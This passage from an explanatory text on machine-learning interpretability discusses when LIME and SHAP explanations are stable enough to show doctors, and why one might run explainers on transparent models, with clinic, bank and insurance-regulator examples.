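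Both bars would have looked stable in a test that changed only the seed. The bar for cholesterol changes sign depending on the bins and the bandwidth, so the clinic should leave it out. It could keep the bar for blood pressure, with a note that LIME's surrogate reproduces less than half of the variation in the model's outputs.

A stable bar can still mislead, as the temperature bar did in the glue example, so the clinic should also enter a different blood pressure for the patient into the boosted trees and check whether the prediction changes as the bar suggests. It should choose all settings and tests in advance, so that nobody can keep adjusting them until the chart looks convincing.

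If no bar passes these tests, the clinic shouldn't show a chart. It can instead tell doctors the prediction, the model's error rate for similar patients, and how the prediction changes when a few inputs are altered.

### When to run an explainer on a transparent model

The clearest reason to run LIME or SHAP on a model that people can already read is to test the explainer, as the clinic did with its additive model.

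An explainer can also describe different types of model in one format. Suppose k-NN gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of narrowed arteries, while the additive model gives 60 per cent. The k-NN prediction comes from five neighbours and the additive model's from eight curves, so it's hard to compare them directly. SHAP can express both predictions as contributions in percentage points, measured from each model's average prediction over the same patients. If age contributes 0 points in one model and 25 in the other, the clinic can check how the models themselves use age, and might find that k-NN's scaling gives it very little weight.

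A bank that uses logistic regression for small loans and boosted trees for large ones might use SHAP for both so that its letters to customers have a common format. SHAP would be redundant for the small loans, but staff would need to learn only one kind of explanation. The bank could calculate the SHAP values for the logistic regression with the exact formula instead of sampling.

A simple model can still be hidden from everyone but its owner. A regulator who can submit test cases to an insurer's pricing system but can't see the formula has to treat the system as a black box, even if it consists of three numbers and a sum. An explainer may help the regulator decide which cases to submit next. If the insurer later discloses the formula, the regulator can check the explanations against it.
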